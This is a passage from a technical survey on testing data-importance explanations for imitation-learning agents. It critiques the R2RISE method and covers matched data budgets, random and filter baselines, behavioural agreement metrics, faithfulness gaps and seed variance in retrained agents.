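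One way to see how bad this is would be to make the map twice with different random masks and correlate the results. If the effects of the snippets simply add up, and training and evaluation add no noise, the expected correlation is roughly

N / (N + p)

where N is the number of masks and p is now the number of snippets. Koprolin and colleagues ran this kind of check on a weather model with a mask grid of 648 cells. The correlation between independent maps rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. The formula predicts 0.05 and 0.61, so it seems to be a fair guide.

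For R2RISE it gives a correlation of 100/2,100, or about 0.05, so a second map of the same demonstrations would have almost nothing in common with the first. With 1,000 masks the correlation would be 0.33, and with 2,500 it would be 0.56. Noise from training and evaluation would lower all these figures. To match the weather model's ratio of masks to cells, R2RISE would need about 3,200 trained agents per map.

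Even large numbers of masks do not guarantee a stable result. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) tested RISE on 1,000 photographs with three independent sets of 32,768 masks each. When the masks kept each cell with probability 0.5, the maps converged for only 389 photographs.

A researcher who can do 100 training runs would do better to score each of the 20 trajectories as a whole. The expected correlation is then 100/120, or 0.83, before accounting for training noise, but the scores no longer identify particular moments.

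The maps also look like noise. Zheng and colleagues saw no pattern in them and inferred that the important frames are scattered. But neighbouring snippets usually show nearly the same scene, so a reliable map should probably give many of them similar scores. The frames they extracted as important show the ship destroying enemies and the ball bouncing off bricks, walls and the paddle. These are plausible choices, but such events are common in these games, so a random selection of frames might contain many of them too.

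### Training on the top and bottom snippets

In the main test of R2RISE, Zheng and colleagues trained new agents on the highest-scored snippets and compared them with agents trained on an equal amount of the lowest-scored ones. If the scores are right, the agents trained on the highest-scored snippets should earn higher returns. They did better in all three games, based on averages over ten trials at each amount of data, with 20 evaluation episodes per trial. The researchers report one t-test per game, each with p < 0.01.

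| Game | Share of data in the reported test | t | How the gap changes with more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 50% | 3.00 | Small at first, then wider |
| Breakout | 50% | 4.65 | Clear up to about 60%, then the curves converge |
| Space Invaders | 10% | 3.24 | The curves meet early |

The 60% figure for Breakout comes from the preprint, and the early meeting in Space Invaders from the thesis. These results are the best evidence that the scores contain some information. They are possible even though the map is unstable, because a test on half the data adds up the effects of 1,000 snippets. A ranking that correlates at only 0.2 with the true effects can produce a clear difference between the two halves and still be useless for deciding whether any one snippet matters.

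The t-tests are less convincing than they appear from their p-values, because all ten trials at a given amount of data used the same selection of frames. A significant result therefore shows that these two selections lead to different returns, which can happen even when the ranking is meaningless. Zheng and colleagues argued from the first experiment that random selections of equal size perform differently. If the scores were pure chance, the "top" selection would still have the higher return half the time, and it would have the higher return in all three games one time in eight.

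Comparing the top selection with many random ones would settle this, but the main curves compare it only with the bottom selection. They also can't show, then, whether the top snippets are especially useful or the bottom snippets especially poor.

The paper reports tests for only three of what were probably 15 comparisons (five masking levels in each of three games). These tests use 50% of the data in two games and 10% in the third, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If each test compares ten trials with ten others, the p-values for BeamRider and Space Invaders are about 0.008 and 0.005. Neither result would remain significant after a standard (Bonferroni) correction for 15 comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 0.003, but the Breakout result would.

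Above 50%, the top and bottom selections overlap under any ranking, and the overlap grows as the selections get larger. The top 60% and the bottom 60% of the snippets share a third of their material, and the top 90% and the bottom 90% share 89%. This explains why the curves converge more simply than Zheng and colleagues' suspicion that larger selections contain more ordinary or redundant frames. Only the comparisons up to 50% are between completely different sets of frames. In the thesis, Zheng suggests using the point where the curves meet to judge whether a dataset is large enough, but that would require separating the effect of redundancy from that of the overlap.

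BeamRider shows the opposite pattern, with the gap growing as the selections become more alike. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that the most important frames set the upper limit of performance. That is possible, since the two selections at 90% differ only in whether they leave out the most or the least important tenth of frames. But the variation between results also grew with the amount of data, and the agent trained on all the data scored 1,884 in this game. The wider gap may partly reflect training that had become erratic.

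### Using one algorithm's mask to train another

Behaviour cloning is usually the quickest of the three algorithms to train, so R2RISE would be much faster if behaviour cloning's importance map also worked for the other two. Zheng and colleagues tested this by training agents on the top snippets from another algorithm's map. This time they included random masks for comparison, but the three accounts of the results disagree.

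| Account | Agent trained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | GAIL | The behaviour cloning mask works about as well as GAIL's own, and both beat random |
| Published paper | BCO in the text, GAIL in the caption | BCO's own mask is best at most checkpoints, and the other two still beat random |
| Thesis | BCO | BCO's own mask is best, the others beat random only late in training, and the behaviour cloning mask is sometimes worse than random |
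| Thesis | GAIL | GAIL's own mask is best, and the others beat random slightly |

The caption in the published paper is identical to the preprint's, so it is probably left over from the earlier version. The corresponding caption in the thesis names BCO.

In the preprint, Zheng and colleagues suggest that a faster method such as behaviour cloning could supply the map when the target algorithm is slow to train. In the thesis, however, Zheng recommends against using one model's map to select data for another, even when both learn from identical demonstrations. The thesis reports results for two target algorithms, so its recommendation deserves more weight. None of the three accounts gives a statistical test for these learning curves.

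They also compared the maps directly by scaling two maps to the same range and displaying the difference between them as an image, with black meaning no difference. Most of the image was close to black, which they took as a sign of similarity. But most scores in a noisy map lie near the middle of its range, so the image can be mostly dark even when the maps are unrelated. For example, two unrelated maps of 2,000 normally distributed random scores, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, would differ by only about 0.16 on average. Comparing one map with a shuffled copy of the other would have shown how dark the image gets by chance.

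### Costs and later methods

Zheng and colleagues train one agent per mask and rely on the number of masks to average out the noise, though they suggest that training several agents per mask would help. They also acknowledge that hundreds of training runs are impractical if one run takes days. With three games, three algorithms and 100 masks for each combination of game and algorithm, the method requires 900 agents before any validation. They say it would be unsafe to treat the patterns in the extracted frames as a global explanation of how to do the task.

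Later work on demonstrations mostly tries to estimate the effect of retraining with less retraining. *DataMIL* (2025) uses datamodels, functions that predict how well a model would perform if trained on a given subset of the data. The simplest datamodels add up one contribution per item in the subset. R2RISE with the corrected formula is in effect a crude datamodel of this kind, fitted to 100 subsets. Agia and colleagues use a single trained policy and its rollouts to estimate each demonstration's influence on the expected return.

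Two methods from November 2026 go further. *GUILD* (2026) calculates how performance would change if each trajectory counted slightly more or less in training. To avoid time-consuming rollouts, it measures performance by the error in predicting actions on a small set of target demonstrations. However, Lazzati and colleagues found with robot policies that prediction error can be a poor guide to success. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) chooses data without a training run. It passes the candidate and target demonstrations through a pretrained policy and scores the candidates using the policy's internal representations and action errors. These scores do not depend on the return of any agent trained on the selected data, so retraining is still necessary to check them.

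## Giving every comparison the same data budget

A retrained agent's performance depends on which data it learned from, how much data it had, and how long it trained. If one agent in a comparison had more data or trained for longer, the difference in return may be unrelated to the explanation.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a method scores every frame in a set of demonstrations, and agents trained on the top 10% of frames reach 80% of the return of agents trained on all of them. If agents trained on random 10% subsets reach 76%, the ranking accounts for only 4 percentage points, so the 80% alone is not strong evidence that the method found the frames that matter.

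Small random subsets of demonstration data often recover most of the performance achieved with the full dataset. In *Offline Behavioral Data Selection*, Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) trained behaviour cloning agents on random parts of large datasets for three simulated robots. About 5% of the data was enough for 90% of the full performance, and 1% was enough for half. Image classifiers needed about 20% and 4% to reach the same levels. On such robot data, reaching 90% with the top-ranked 5% would not be evidence for the ranking, because a random 5% does as well.

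### What to hold equal

A tester can match several quantities:

- **Demonstrations:** the number of complete recordings.
- **Transitions:** the number of single steps, each an observation with its action.
- **Tokens:** the units of text a language-model agent processes. One step may contain a short command and the next a long web page, so equal steps do not mean equal tokens.
- **Gradient updates:** how many times training adjusts the network's weights.
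- **Passes over each example:** how many times training uses the same transition, also called exposure.
- **Environment steps:** how long the agent acts during training. This matters for algorithms such as GAIL, which learn partly by acting.

Matching the number of demonstrations often rules out matching the number of transitions. Fifty demonstrations of 150 steps contain 7,500 transitions, and fifty of 300 steps contain 15,000. Dropping 25 of the longer demonstrations makes the transition counts equal, but then the agent trained on them learns from half as many starting positions as the other.

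When training sets differ in size, models trained on them cannot receive both the same number of updates and the same number of passes over their data. Suppose the full set has 100,000 frames and each update uses 100 of them.

| Training set | Updates | Passes over each frame |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 frames | 10,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 frames, same updates | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 frames, same passes | 1,000 | 10 |

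An agent trained on the subset therefore either sees each frame ten times as often or gets a tenth as much training. Agents trained on two different subsets of 10,000 frames can have the same repetition and the same amount of training, which is another reason to compare a selection with random selections rather than with the full data.

The unit of the data budget matters because equal numbers of demonstrations can contain very different numbers of transitions. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) compared ways of selecting from 300 demonstrations by operators of mixed skill, taken from robomimic, a public collection of recordings from simulated robot arms, with the number of demonstrations and training updates held equal. In the Square task, where the arm places a square nut on a rod, the 75 shortest demonstrations averaged 159 steps, or about 11,900 transitions in total. The 75 selected by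 a diversity score averaged 403 steps, or about 30,200 transitions. The second set contained 2.5 times as much data but produced worse agents, with 41.7% success against 63.0%. The extra transitions didn't help, although the fixed number of updates also meant fewer training passes over each one.

### Matching exposure

In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained policies on robomimic demonstrations from two operators labelled Better and two labelled Worse. They asked how many Worse demonstrations are as useful as one Better demonstration, a ratio they call the data multiple, k. On the Square task, k was 1.55, so 62 Worse demonstrations were about as good as 40 Better ones.

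The Worse demonstrations were also 1.93 times as long on average. With a fixed number of updates, training therefore used each of their transitions only about half as often. To equalise this, Guo and colleagues increased the number of updates for the Worse data to

U = ⌊U₀ × M_W / M_B⌋

where U₀ is the original number of updates, M_W and M_B are the numbers of Worse and Better transitions, and the brackets mean rounding down. Each update used 100 sequences of 10 steps, so the exposure of a transition is U × 1,000 / M. For illustration, take U₀ = 200,000, M_B = 15,000 and M_W = 29,000. Without the correction, training uses each Better transition about 13,300 times and each Worse one about 6,900 times. The formula gives 386,666 updates for the Worse data, which brings its exposure up to 13,300 as well.

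The correction made little difference. Over eight repeats with 40 and 100 demonstrations, it lowered ln k by 0.07, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.19. At the upper end of that interval, unequal exposure would explain about a third of the gap between the groups. The correction also introduces a new inequality, because it gives the Worse agents nearly twice as many updates. This seems fairly harmless here, since doubling every agent's training changed k by only 2%.

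The time limit in evaluation mattered much more. Policies trained on slow demonstrations finish late, and under robomimic's 25-second limit a late success counts as a failure. Raising the limit to 100 seconds lowered k from 1.55 to 1.11 on Square, but only from 1.88 to 1.61 on another task, moving a can between bins. A selection of short demonstrations can therefore beat a random one just because the agents trained on it move faster.

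The study also found that the values of demonstrations are not additive. If each Worse demonstration were still worth 1/1.55 of a Better one in a mixed set, a set with equal numbers of both would need 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1.55) = 1.22 times as many demonstrations as an all-Better set, but it needed 13% more than that. Longer demonstrations supply 66% of the training sequences in such a mixture, so Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sampler that drew every demonstration equally often. The excess was 14% with this sampler and 15% with the usual one.

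Even with the two Better operators, policies trained on 40 demonstrations from one succeeded more often than policies trained on 40 drawn from both. A ranking that happens to favour one operator could therefore beat a random mixture without identifying which individual recordings are more useful. To check for this, a tester can compare the ranking's selection with random selections that have the same share of recordings from each operator.

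### Data size against update count

In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) varied the amount of data and the amount of training separately. They fine-tuned a large pretrained robot policy to move a chess king between two named squares in simulation, using 100 to 10,000 demonstrations and 1,000 to 237,000 training updates. They tested each resulting policy in 1,000 trials.

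| Updates | Success with 1,000 demonstrations | Success with 10,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 4,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 9,000 | 10% | 11% |
| 165,000 | 32% | 60% |

One pass over the 10,000 demonstrations takes 165,000 updates, so one pass over 1,000 takes about 16,500. At 9,000 updates neither policy had finished its first pass, and both had learned from the same number of frames. Kripner and Straka found that a policy trained on a smaller dataset generally did as well as one trained on a larger dataset until the first pass over the smaller dataset was complete, and did worse after that.

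A keep-and-retrain test can give badly misleading results for this reason. With 9,000 updates, an agent retrained on any tenth of the data would appear to perform almost as well as one trained on all of it, and the tester might attribute this to the ranking. Training should be long enough for the full-data agent to benefit from its extra data.

The agents being compared must also be at the same stage of the training schedule. For the largest dataset, a checkpoint taken while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) was still constant succeeded 29% of the time. After a short period of further training, during which the learning rate fell to zero, the agent succeeded 60% of the time. Comparing one agent before this stage with another after it could easily hide the effect of any selection. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the 31-point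 gap is well outside the evaluation error of about 3 points.

### Baselines from loose to strict

Matching the amount of data is only a first step, because a selection can differ from random data in ways unrelated to importance. Each baseline in the table rules out a different alternative reason for a selection's success.

| Baseline, with the same budget | Rival explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
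| Uniformly random material | Any data of this amount would do |
| Random material with the same episode lengths and task phases | The selection just favours short episodes or certain phases |
| Random contiguous segments | Unbroken sequences are easier to learn from |
| A simple quality filter that ignores the agent | The selection finds good data, not what this agent relies on |
| The least important material | The order of the ranking makes no difference |

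A single uniformly random subset may be unusually good or bad by chance, so a tester should draw several and train more than one agent on each. Xu and colleagues drew three subsets of 75 demonstrations for Square, and the agents trained on them succeeded 62.5%, 60.7% and 59.8% of the time.

**The same lengths and phases.** Length needs its own control because many scores for demonstrations mostly measure it. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) tested spectral arc length, a published smoothness score, on demonstrations from better and worse operators. The score ranked the better operator's demonstration higher 95.2% of the time, and length alone did so 95.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. Among 40 demonstrations of similar length, the figure for smoothness fell to 62.8%, which is not clearly above chance.

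Bedi (2026) found the same problem in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, where successful recordings took about 325 steps and faulty ones ran to the 500-step limit. Several scores separated the two groups perfectly, but some of those scores did no better than chance once Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps.

Xu and colleagues showed an exact link between length and a score meant to measure the frequency content of a movement. The score equals T² times the average squared distance of the arm from the origin, where T is the number of steps. That distance varies little between demonstrations, so the score is nearly a measure of length. On Square, selecting by this score gave the same 150 demonstrations as taking the shortest half.

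The random frames should also match the selected frames by phase. If half the selected frames come from grasping, half of the random frames should too. The comparison then shows whether the method found the right grasping frames or only found that grasping matters.

**Contiguous segments.** Many policies learn from short sequences rather than single frames. A block of 100 neighbouring frames contains 91 complete sequences of 10, whereas 100 scattered frames may contain none. Scattered random frames are therefore too weak a baseline for a method that selects blocks, which should be compared with random contiguous segments. If a method selects scattered frames, the random frames should be equally scattered.

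**A simple quality filter** is a hard baseline to beat. When Xu and colleagues kept half of the Square demonstrations, selecting them at random gave 70.7% success, keeping the shortest gave 76.5%, and keeping those with the least jerk (abrupt change in acceleration) gave 77.6%. Their implementation of CUPID, the influence method of Agia and colleagues, gave 77.2%. CUPID needed three trained policies, 300 rollouts and about 36 hours of GPU time to rank the demonstrations, while the filters needed only the recordings.

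The result doesn't show that CUPID merely filters by length, because its ranking had a correlation of only −0.14 with length. It must have chosen rather different demonstrations that were about equally useful. But the success rate alone gives no reason to think that CUPID's scores are more informative about this particular agent than a measure of jerk is.

R2RISE's main test compared the snippets ranked most important with an equal amount of those ranked least important. This shows whether the two ends of the ranking differ, but it exaggerates how good the top is, and a method that can only recognise useless frames would easily pass. In the invented example, the top 10% reached 80% of the full return and random subsets reached 76%. If the bottom 10% reached 60%, the gap between top and bottom would be 20 points, but 16 of those would come from the bottom doing worse than random.

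On Square, with 75 demonstrations, the shortest recordings gave 63.0% success, while the diversity score, which favoured long recordings from less skilled operators, gave 41.7%. Someone who compared only these two would report a 21-point advantage for short demonstrations, even though they beat the original random subset by only half a point.

### Why one budget is not enough

A good selection tends to score about the same as a random one when the data budget is very small, because neither agent learns the task and both score near zero. The gap tends to close again when the budget covers nearly all the data, because the two agents then learn from much the same material, as in R2RISE's largest selections. A performance ceiling may also narrow the gap. On the can task, random selections of 75 demonstrations already gave 94.7% success and the full set 96.7%, so even a perfect ranking had little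 room to improve on random selection.

The Square results from Xu and colleagues show how much the outcome of a comparison depends on the data budget. The first row gives success rates for random selection, and the other rows give differences from those rates in percentage points. Training on all 300 demonstrations gave a success rate of 79.7%.

| Selection | 25% kept | 50% kept | 75% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
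| Random | 62.5% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| Shortest | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.2 |
| CUPID | +0.3 | +6.5 | +5.8 |
| Diversity score | −20.8 | −2.2 | +0.8 |

At 25%, CUPID looks no better than chance. The diversity score looks very harmful at 25% but harmless at 75%. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the gain from the shortest demonstrations at 50% and the loss from the diversity score at 25% remained significant, so the other results are suggestive at best.

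Results at small budgets differ if the agent is already partly competent. Khanal, A V and Rana (2026), in *DISEIL*, started from policies that succeeded about half the time and compared ways of choosing which new demonstrations to request from an expert. Every method had the same starting data, expert, retraining schedule and number of new demonstrations. With 20 new demonstrations, *DISEIL*'s lead over the best rival ranged from 0 to 5.6 points across ten settings. In the three settings each tested with budgets of 10, 20 and 40, the lead was largest at 10. A few well-chosen demonstrations could make a visible difference there because the policy did not have to learn the whole task from them.

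A tester should plot performance against budget for the selection and for each baseline, because a single budget can favour one method. In their experiments on robot data, Lee and colleagues kept as many trajectories as there were successful ones in the dataset, or half the dataset if that number was unknown. This is sensible for cleaning data, but it tests the ranking at the budget where a method that separates successes from failures does best.

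The tester can also use the curves to measure how much random data it takes to match the selection, much as the data multiple does for operators. If the top 10% of frames and a random 13% both reach 80% of the full return, the selection is worth 1.3 times its size in random data. This ratio is easier to compare between tasks than a 4-point difference in score, whose meaning depends on how steep the curve is.

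### Keeping only the best recordings

Without a matched random baseline, a selection experiment can be hard to interpret even when its result is clear. In *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022) trained behaviour cloning policies on a real robot arm with only the highest-scoring trajectories. When the task was to pick up a glass lid and place it on a chopping board, the full set of 616 trajectories gave a score of 0.818. The top 90% and the top 70% both gave 0.789, and the top 50% gave 0.723. In three other tasks, the top 90% also scored slightly below the full set.

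Discarding the weaker trajectories therefore did not help, which is unsurprising because a scripted controller had produced mostly good ones. We can't tell from this result whether the scores were informative, because a random half might also have scored 0.723, or far less. The evidence is also thin, since with only 12 trials per agent, the 0.723 is uncertain by about 0.06.

Later comparisons include the missing control and separate two questions that the 2022 result combined. Xu and colleagues found that some selections beat random ones of the same size, but none significantly beat the full data. The comparison with random selection is the relevant one for judging an importance ranking, while the comparison with the full data matters for building a better robot.

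Matched controls can also show that a filter does harm. Bassi tested a second published smoothness score, which measures how far a recorded movement differs from a smoothed copy. Behaviour cloning on the demonstrations rated best by this score gave 24% success on the can task, compared with 36% for random selections of the same size. Successful grasps in this task need large, decisive movements, whereas failed attempts hover gently near the can and look smooth. With a different type of policy, the score still ranked last, but the gap was no longer clear. Selecting by jerk had made no detectable difference with the first policy, but with the second it did better than both random selection and the full data. Data that is good for one type of policy may therefore be no better than average for another.

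Bedi had 80 demonstrations, 64 of which contained a deliberate fault in which the gripper opened too early. Training on all 80 gave 3.3% success, and training on only the 16 clean ones gave 93.3%. Bedi did not train on a random 16 for comparison, but that sample would have contained only about three clean demonstrations, so the faulty ones probably did cause the low success rate.

The results for the filters are harder to interpret. Each filter kept 60 demonstrations, at least 44 of which had to be faulty. Even a perfect filter would only have lowered the share of faulty demonstrations from 80% to 73%, yet the policies from one filter succeeded 90% of the time. A random selection of 60 would contain 12 clean demonstrations on average. Without training policies on such random selections, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the filter and how much from the policy's sensitivity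 to small changes in its data.

In *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026), a follow-up by Bedi, choosing the best filter separately for each phase of a task did worse than using one filter throughout. For every phase, the best filter was different in each task.

### When coverage beats importance

Individually important items can make a poor training set if they are too alike. Lei and colleagues selected 1,024 observation-action pairs from each of nine datasets. Choosing the pairs with the highest reward, or with the highest action value, did worse than random selection on all nine. On one dataset for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, random selection scored 50.0 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while selecting by reward scored 6.9 and selecting by action value scored 7.7. The researchers repeated each selection until it was as large as the original dataset, so all the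 agents had the same amount of training. They think the likely cause of the poor scores is a lack of diversity, which was also the problem with training the delivery robot only on junction frames.

Their own method keeps pairs that have a high action value but come from rarely visited states, and it takes more of them from early in the episode. The preference for early steps follows from a bound on how much return the agent can lose:

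loss ≤ Σₜ (T − t) εₜ

where εₜ is the error at step t and T is the length of the episode. An early error counts for more because it can spoil everything after it. If εₜ shrinks with the square root of the number of examples nₜ from that step, the best allocation is

nₜ ∝ ((T − t)² Cₜ)^(1/3)

where Cₜ measures how far the recorded states at step t differ from those an expert would visit. With equal Cₜ and a 100-step episode, the first step should get about 4.6 times as many examples as step 90. In practice Cₜ is hard to estimate, so the method uses a simple decreasing schedule. It beat random selection on all nine datasets, though sometimes only just: 54.0 against 50.0 in the Hopper example, and 10.5 against 10.1 in the closest case.

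Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, aim for coverage of behaviours instead of states. They cut each demonstration wherever the gripper opens or closes, group similar segments into types, and choose demonstrations to maximise

F = Σ w_c log(1 + n_c) + Σ w_e log(1 + n_e)

Here n_c is the number of times the selection contains segment type c, n_e is the number of times it contains the transition e from one type to another, and the weights are larger for types and transitions that occur in many kinds of demonstration. Because of the logarithm, each repetition adds less than the one before. At equal weight, the first example of a segment type adds log 2, or 0.69, while the tenth adds about 0.10.

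Training on half the demonstrations, selected by *SIEVE*, for half as many steps could outperform training on the full set. The number of passes over each example stays about the same, so extra repetition cannot explain the result. But *SIEVE* also picks the most typical demonstrations within each group, so part of the gain may come from consistency rather than coverage.

Selecting demonstrations for variety alone is a poor substitute. The diversity score that did so badly on Square rewarded unusual movement paths, and 51 of its 75 demonstrations came from the least skilled operators, compared with 2 from the most skilled. Operator skill was not the whole reason, since two versions of a second diversity score kept identical numbers from each skill group, yet their agents succeeded 47.0% and 58.0% of the time. If a tester suspects that an importance ranking works only because it covers the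 task well, a random selection with the same mix of starting positions and phases is a better control than one that maximises variety.

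## Measuring retrained agents and separating signal from training noise

Even with equal data budgets, a tester still has to decide what to measure on the retrained agents. Return shows whether the selected data was useful for the task. But an explanation is usually about one particular agent, and an agent retrained on the selected data can earn the same return as that agent while behaving quite differently.

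### Return and behavioural agreement

The average return over E test episodes is

J(π) = (1/E) Σₑ Σₜ rₑₜ

where rₑₜ is the reward at step t of episode e. A success rate is the same kind of average, with each episode counting as 1 or 0.

To measure agreement with the original agent's actions, the tester picks a set of states and compares what the two policies do in them. *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* (2022) gives the general form, an average distance between action distributions. With total variation as the distance, it is

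D(π, π₀) = E_{s∼p} [ ½ Σₐ |π(a | s) − π₀(a | s)| ]

Here π₀ is the original policy, π is the retrained policy, and p is the distribution of states. D is 0 when the policies act identically and 1 when they never choose the same action. For continuous actions, *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead uses the absolute difference between the two policies' mean actions.

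Whole rollouts can be compared by where they go. A simple measure in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) is half the summed difference in visit frequencies:

W = ½ Σₛ |v(s) − v₀(s)|

where v(s) and v₀(s) are the shares of time the two agents spend in state s.

Suppose the delivery robot has to cross an open room of three by three squares, from the top left corner to a dock at the bottom right. The original policy goes right whenever it can and otherwise down. A retrained policy goes down whenever it can and otherwise right. Both reach the dock in four moves and earn 20 − 4 = 16. The two policies choose the same action in two of the four states where the original policy acts, so D = 0.5. Each route covers five squares, and the routes share only the first and the last, so W = ½ × 6 × 0.2 = 0.6. If an explanation claimed that certain demonstrations taught the robot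 to follow the top wall, comparing returns alone would not show that the retrained robot doesn't follow it.

How closely two policies appear to agree depends on the states in which their actions are compared. *RevengeBench* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing game-playing policies from their behaviour, compares the reconstruction's actions with the target policy's in states from the target's own games. If the states came from the reconstruction's games, it could score well by visiting only states where the right action is easy to guess.

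High average agreement can also hide a decisive difference. If a retrained robot takes the wrong turn at the junction of the T-shaped corridor but would match the original in the other seven states, D is only 0.125, but the robot's return is −20 instead of 12. Reporting agreement separately for each part of the task helps reveal such differences.

Lazzati and colleagues' finding that action error can be a poor guide to success also holds on a real robot arm. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared 82 trained policies on 25 held-out demonstrations and in 930 attempts to put a ball in a basket. Among policies of the same type trained on the same number of demonstrations, the error in predicting the demonstrator's actions had no detectable relationship with success rate. The type with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts, mostly because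 the arm never left its starting position. The held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure because the demonstrator always moved. Cowling scored the types over different numbers of future steps, so comparisons between types are rough, but comparisons within a type are unaffected.

### The faithfulness gap

Research on data selection has its own definition of faithfulness, which compares a model trained on a subset with one trained on all the data. Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, define the faithfulness gap as

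gap = R(A(S_I)) − R(A(S))

where S is the full training set, S_I the subset, A the training procedure and R the error rate on new data. If the full-data model makes 8% errors and the subset model 12%, the gap is 4 percentage points.

They chose the full-data model as the reference because the more obvious choice, a model trained on the best possible subset, is usually unavailable. Inane and colleagues prove that some classification problems have a good small subset that no selection method can reliably find unless the validation set is much larger than the training set.

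A small gap doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, since two models can make equally many errors on different inputs. Inane and colleagues therefore call a subset faithful only if training on it produces nearly the same distribution of models as training on everything. They prove that for any quantity q that always lies between a and b,

|average q (full data) − average q (subset)| ≤ (b − a) √(G/2)

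G is the sum of squared differences between the average gradient on the subset and the average gradient on the full data, taken at each step of full-data training and weighted by step size and noise level. Computing it requires no retraining. The formula applies to policies as well as classifiers, because a policy's expected return is also bounded. If returns lie between −20 and 12 and G is 0.02, the two average returns differ by at most 32 × 0.1 = 3.2.

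The proof covers gradient descent with added random noise, which only approximates how people usually train networks. It guarantees a small difference when G is small, but the difference may also be small when G is large.

All the experiments used image classifiers. When 10% of the images were kept, the estimated bound correlated with the measured gap at 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.80 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more categories. One selection method, EL2N, produced subsets with both the largest bounds and the largest gaps, so it may account for much of the correlation. Choosing subsets to make G small gave about the same accuracy as existing methods, and Inane and colleagues note that random selection remains a strong baseline. It is not yet known whether the estimate would track differences in an agent's return.

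The stricter definition is the useful one for testing an explanation. Dropping failed demonstrations may produce a better robot, and so a negative gap, but if the original robot had learned habits from those failures, the retrained robot no longer reproduces its behavior.

### Why the same recipe gives different agents

Two training runs on the same data usually start from different random weights and process the examples in a different order. Some policies also add random noise during training. The resulting networks differ slightly, and the difference can grow during a rollout. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) describes large swings in the return of behaviour cloning agents between neighbouring checkpoints of a single run.

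Comparing groups of only a few runs can easily produce a false difference. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two groups of five runs of the same reinforcement learning algorithm on a simulated robot and got p = 0.031. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) had already reported a false difference of this kind with p = 0.0016.

The training seed also affects recent robot policies. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained SmolVLA, a pretrained policy that takes images and instructions, on the same 50 demonstrations with four seeds. The four versions succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of ten attempts. Some of this is evaluation noise, since testing the same trained policy twice changed the count by 2 on average across the study. With 200 demonstrations, however, the four versions failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of ten attempts,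 a spread that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.001). Their errors on held-out demonstrations differed by only about 1%.

This randomness affects what a retraining test can establish. According to *MAGIC* (2025), attribution methods based on ordinary retraining predict how a new model would behave on average, not how one specific trained model would have behaved with different data. *MAGIC* fixes the randomness of training to predict the latter. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting the whole distribution of outcomes, because some training examples change the spread without changing the average. A demonstration that makes training less reliable could have this effect, and a comparison of mean returns would miss it.

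### Nineteen replicas as a yardstick

If retrained agents differ from each other anyway, a new agent should not be expected to match the original exactly. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much retrained agents naturally differ and used that spread as the target. Their robot-arm policy had learned from 130 demonstrations of moving a cup, 30 of which taught a wrong release point that toppled the target object. They wanted to know whether a quick edit of the trained policy could replace retraining without those 30. For comparison, they trained 19 replicas, identical except for the seed, on the other 100 demonstrations.

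The differences between three of these replicas served as the baseline for comparing actions. Around the point where the good and bad demonstrations diverge, the replicas' commands differed by 1.81 units on average. The original policy was 3.99 units from a retrained one, and the best edited policy was 3.45 units away. The edit therefore closed (3.99 − 3.45) / (3.99 − 1.81), or about 25%, of the gap. The replicas differed much more near the end of the task, by 7.27 units, which raised their average difference over the whole task to 3.77. Using that average as the baseline would have made the edited policy seem as close to a retrained agent as retrained agents are to each other.

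On the real robot, the original policy succeeded in 5 of 20 trials, a retrained policy in all 20, and the edited policy in 18. The edited policy's success rate was close to the retrained policy's, but its actions were still well outside the spread of the replicas' actions.

With all 19 replicas, Li and colleagues could also run a significance test. They scored how atypical each replica was compared with the others, scored each edited policy in the same way, and calculated

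p = (1 + number of replicas at least as atypical) / (K + 1)

where K is the number of replicas. With 19, the smallest possible p is 1/20 = 0.05. With five it would be 1/6, so no result could be significant at the usual level. Every edited policy was more atypical than all 19 replicas. The score combined the difference in actions with two measures of whether an auditor could detect that the policy had trained on the removed demonstrations, so this p-value alone doesn't show that the actions differed. A large p would not prove equivalence either.

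The same design suits a keep-and-retrain test. The tester trains replicas on all the demonstrations and measures how much they differ, then checks whether agents trained on only the top-ranked demonstrations fall within that spread. If the ranking is informative, agents from the matched random baseline should fall further outside it.

A conclusion can also depend on the original agent. Li and colleagues applied another edit, with the same budget, to three independently trained copies of the original policy. The edit was meant to raise the error on the removed demonstrations to a retrained agent's level, but the error reached 1.83, 0.91 and 1.19 times that level. A general claim about an explanation method therefore needs several original agents, each with its own ranking.

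### Identical behaviour with different internals

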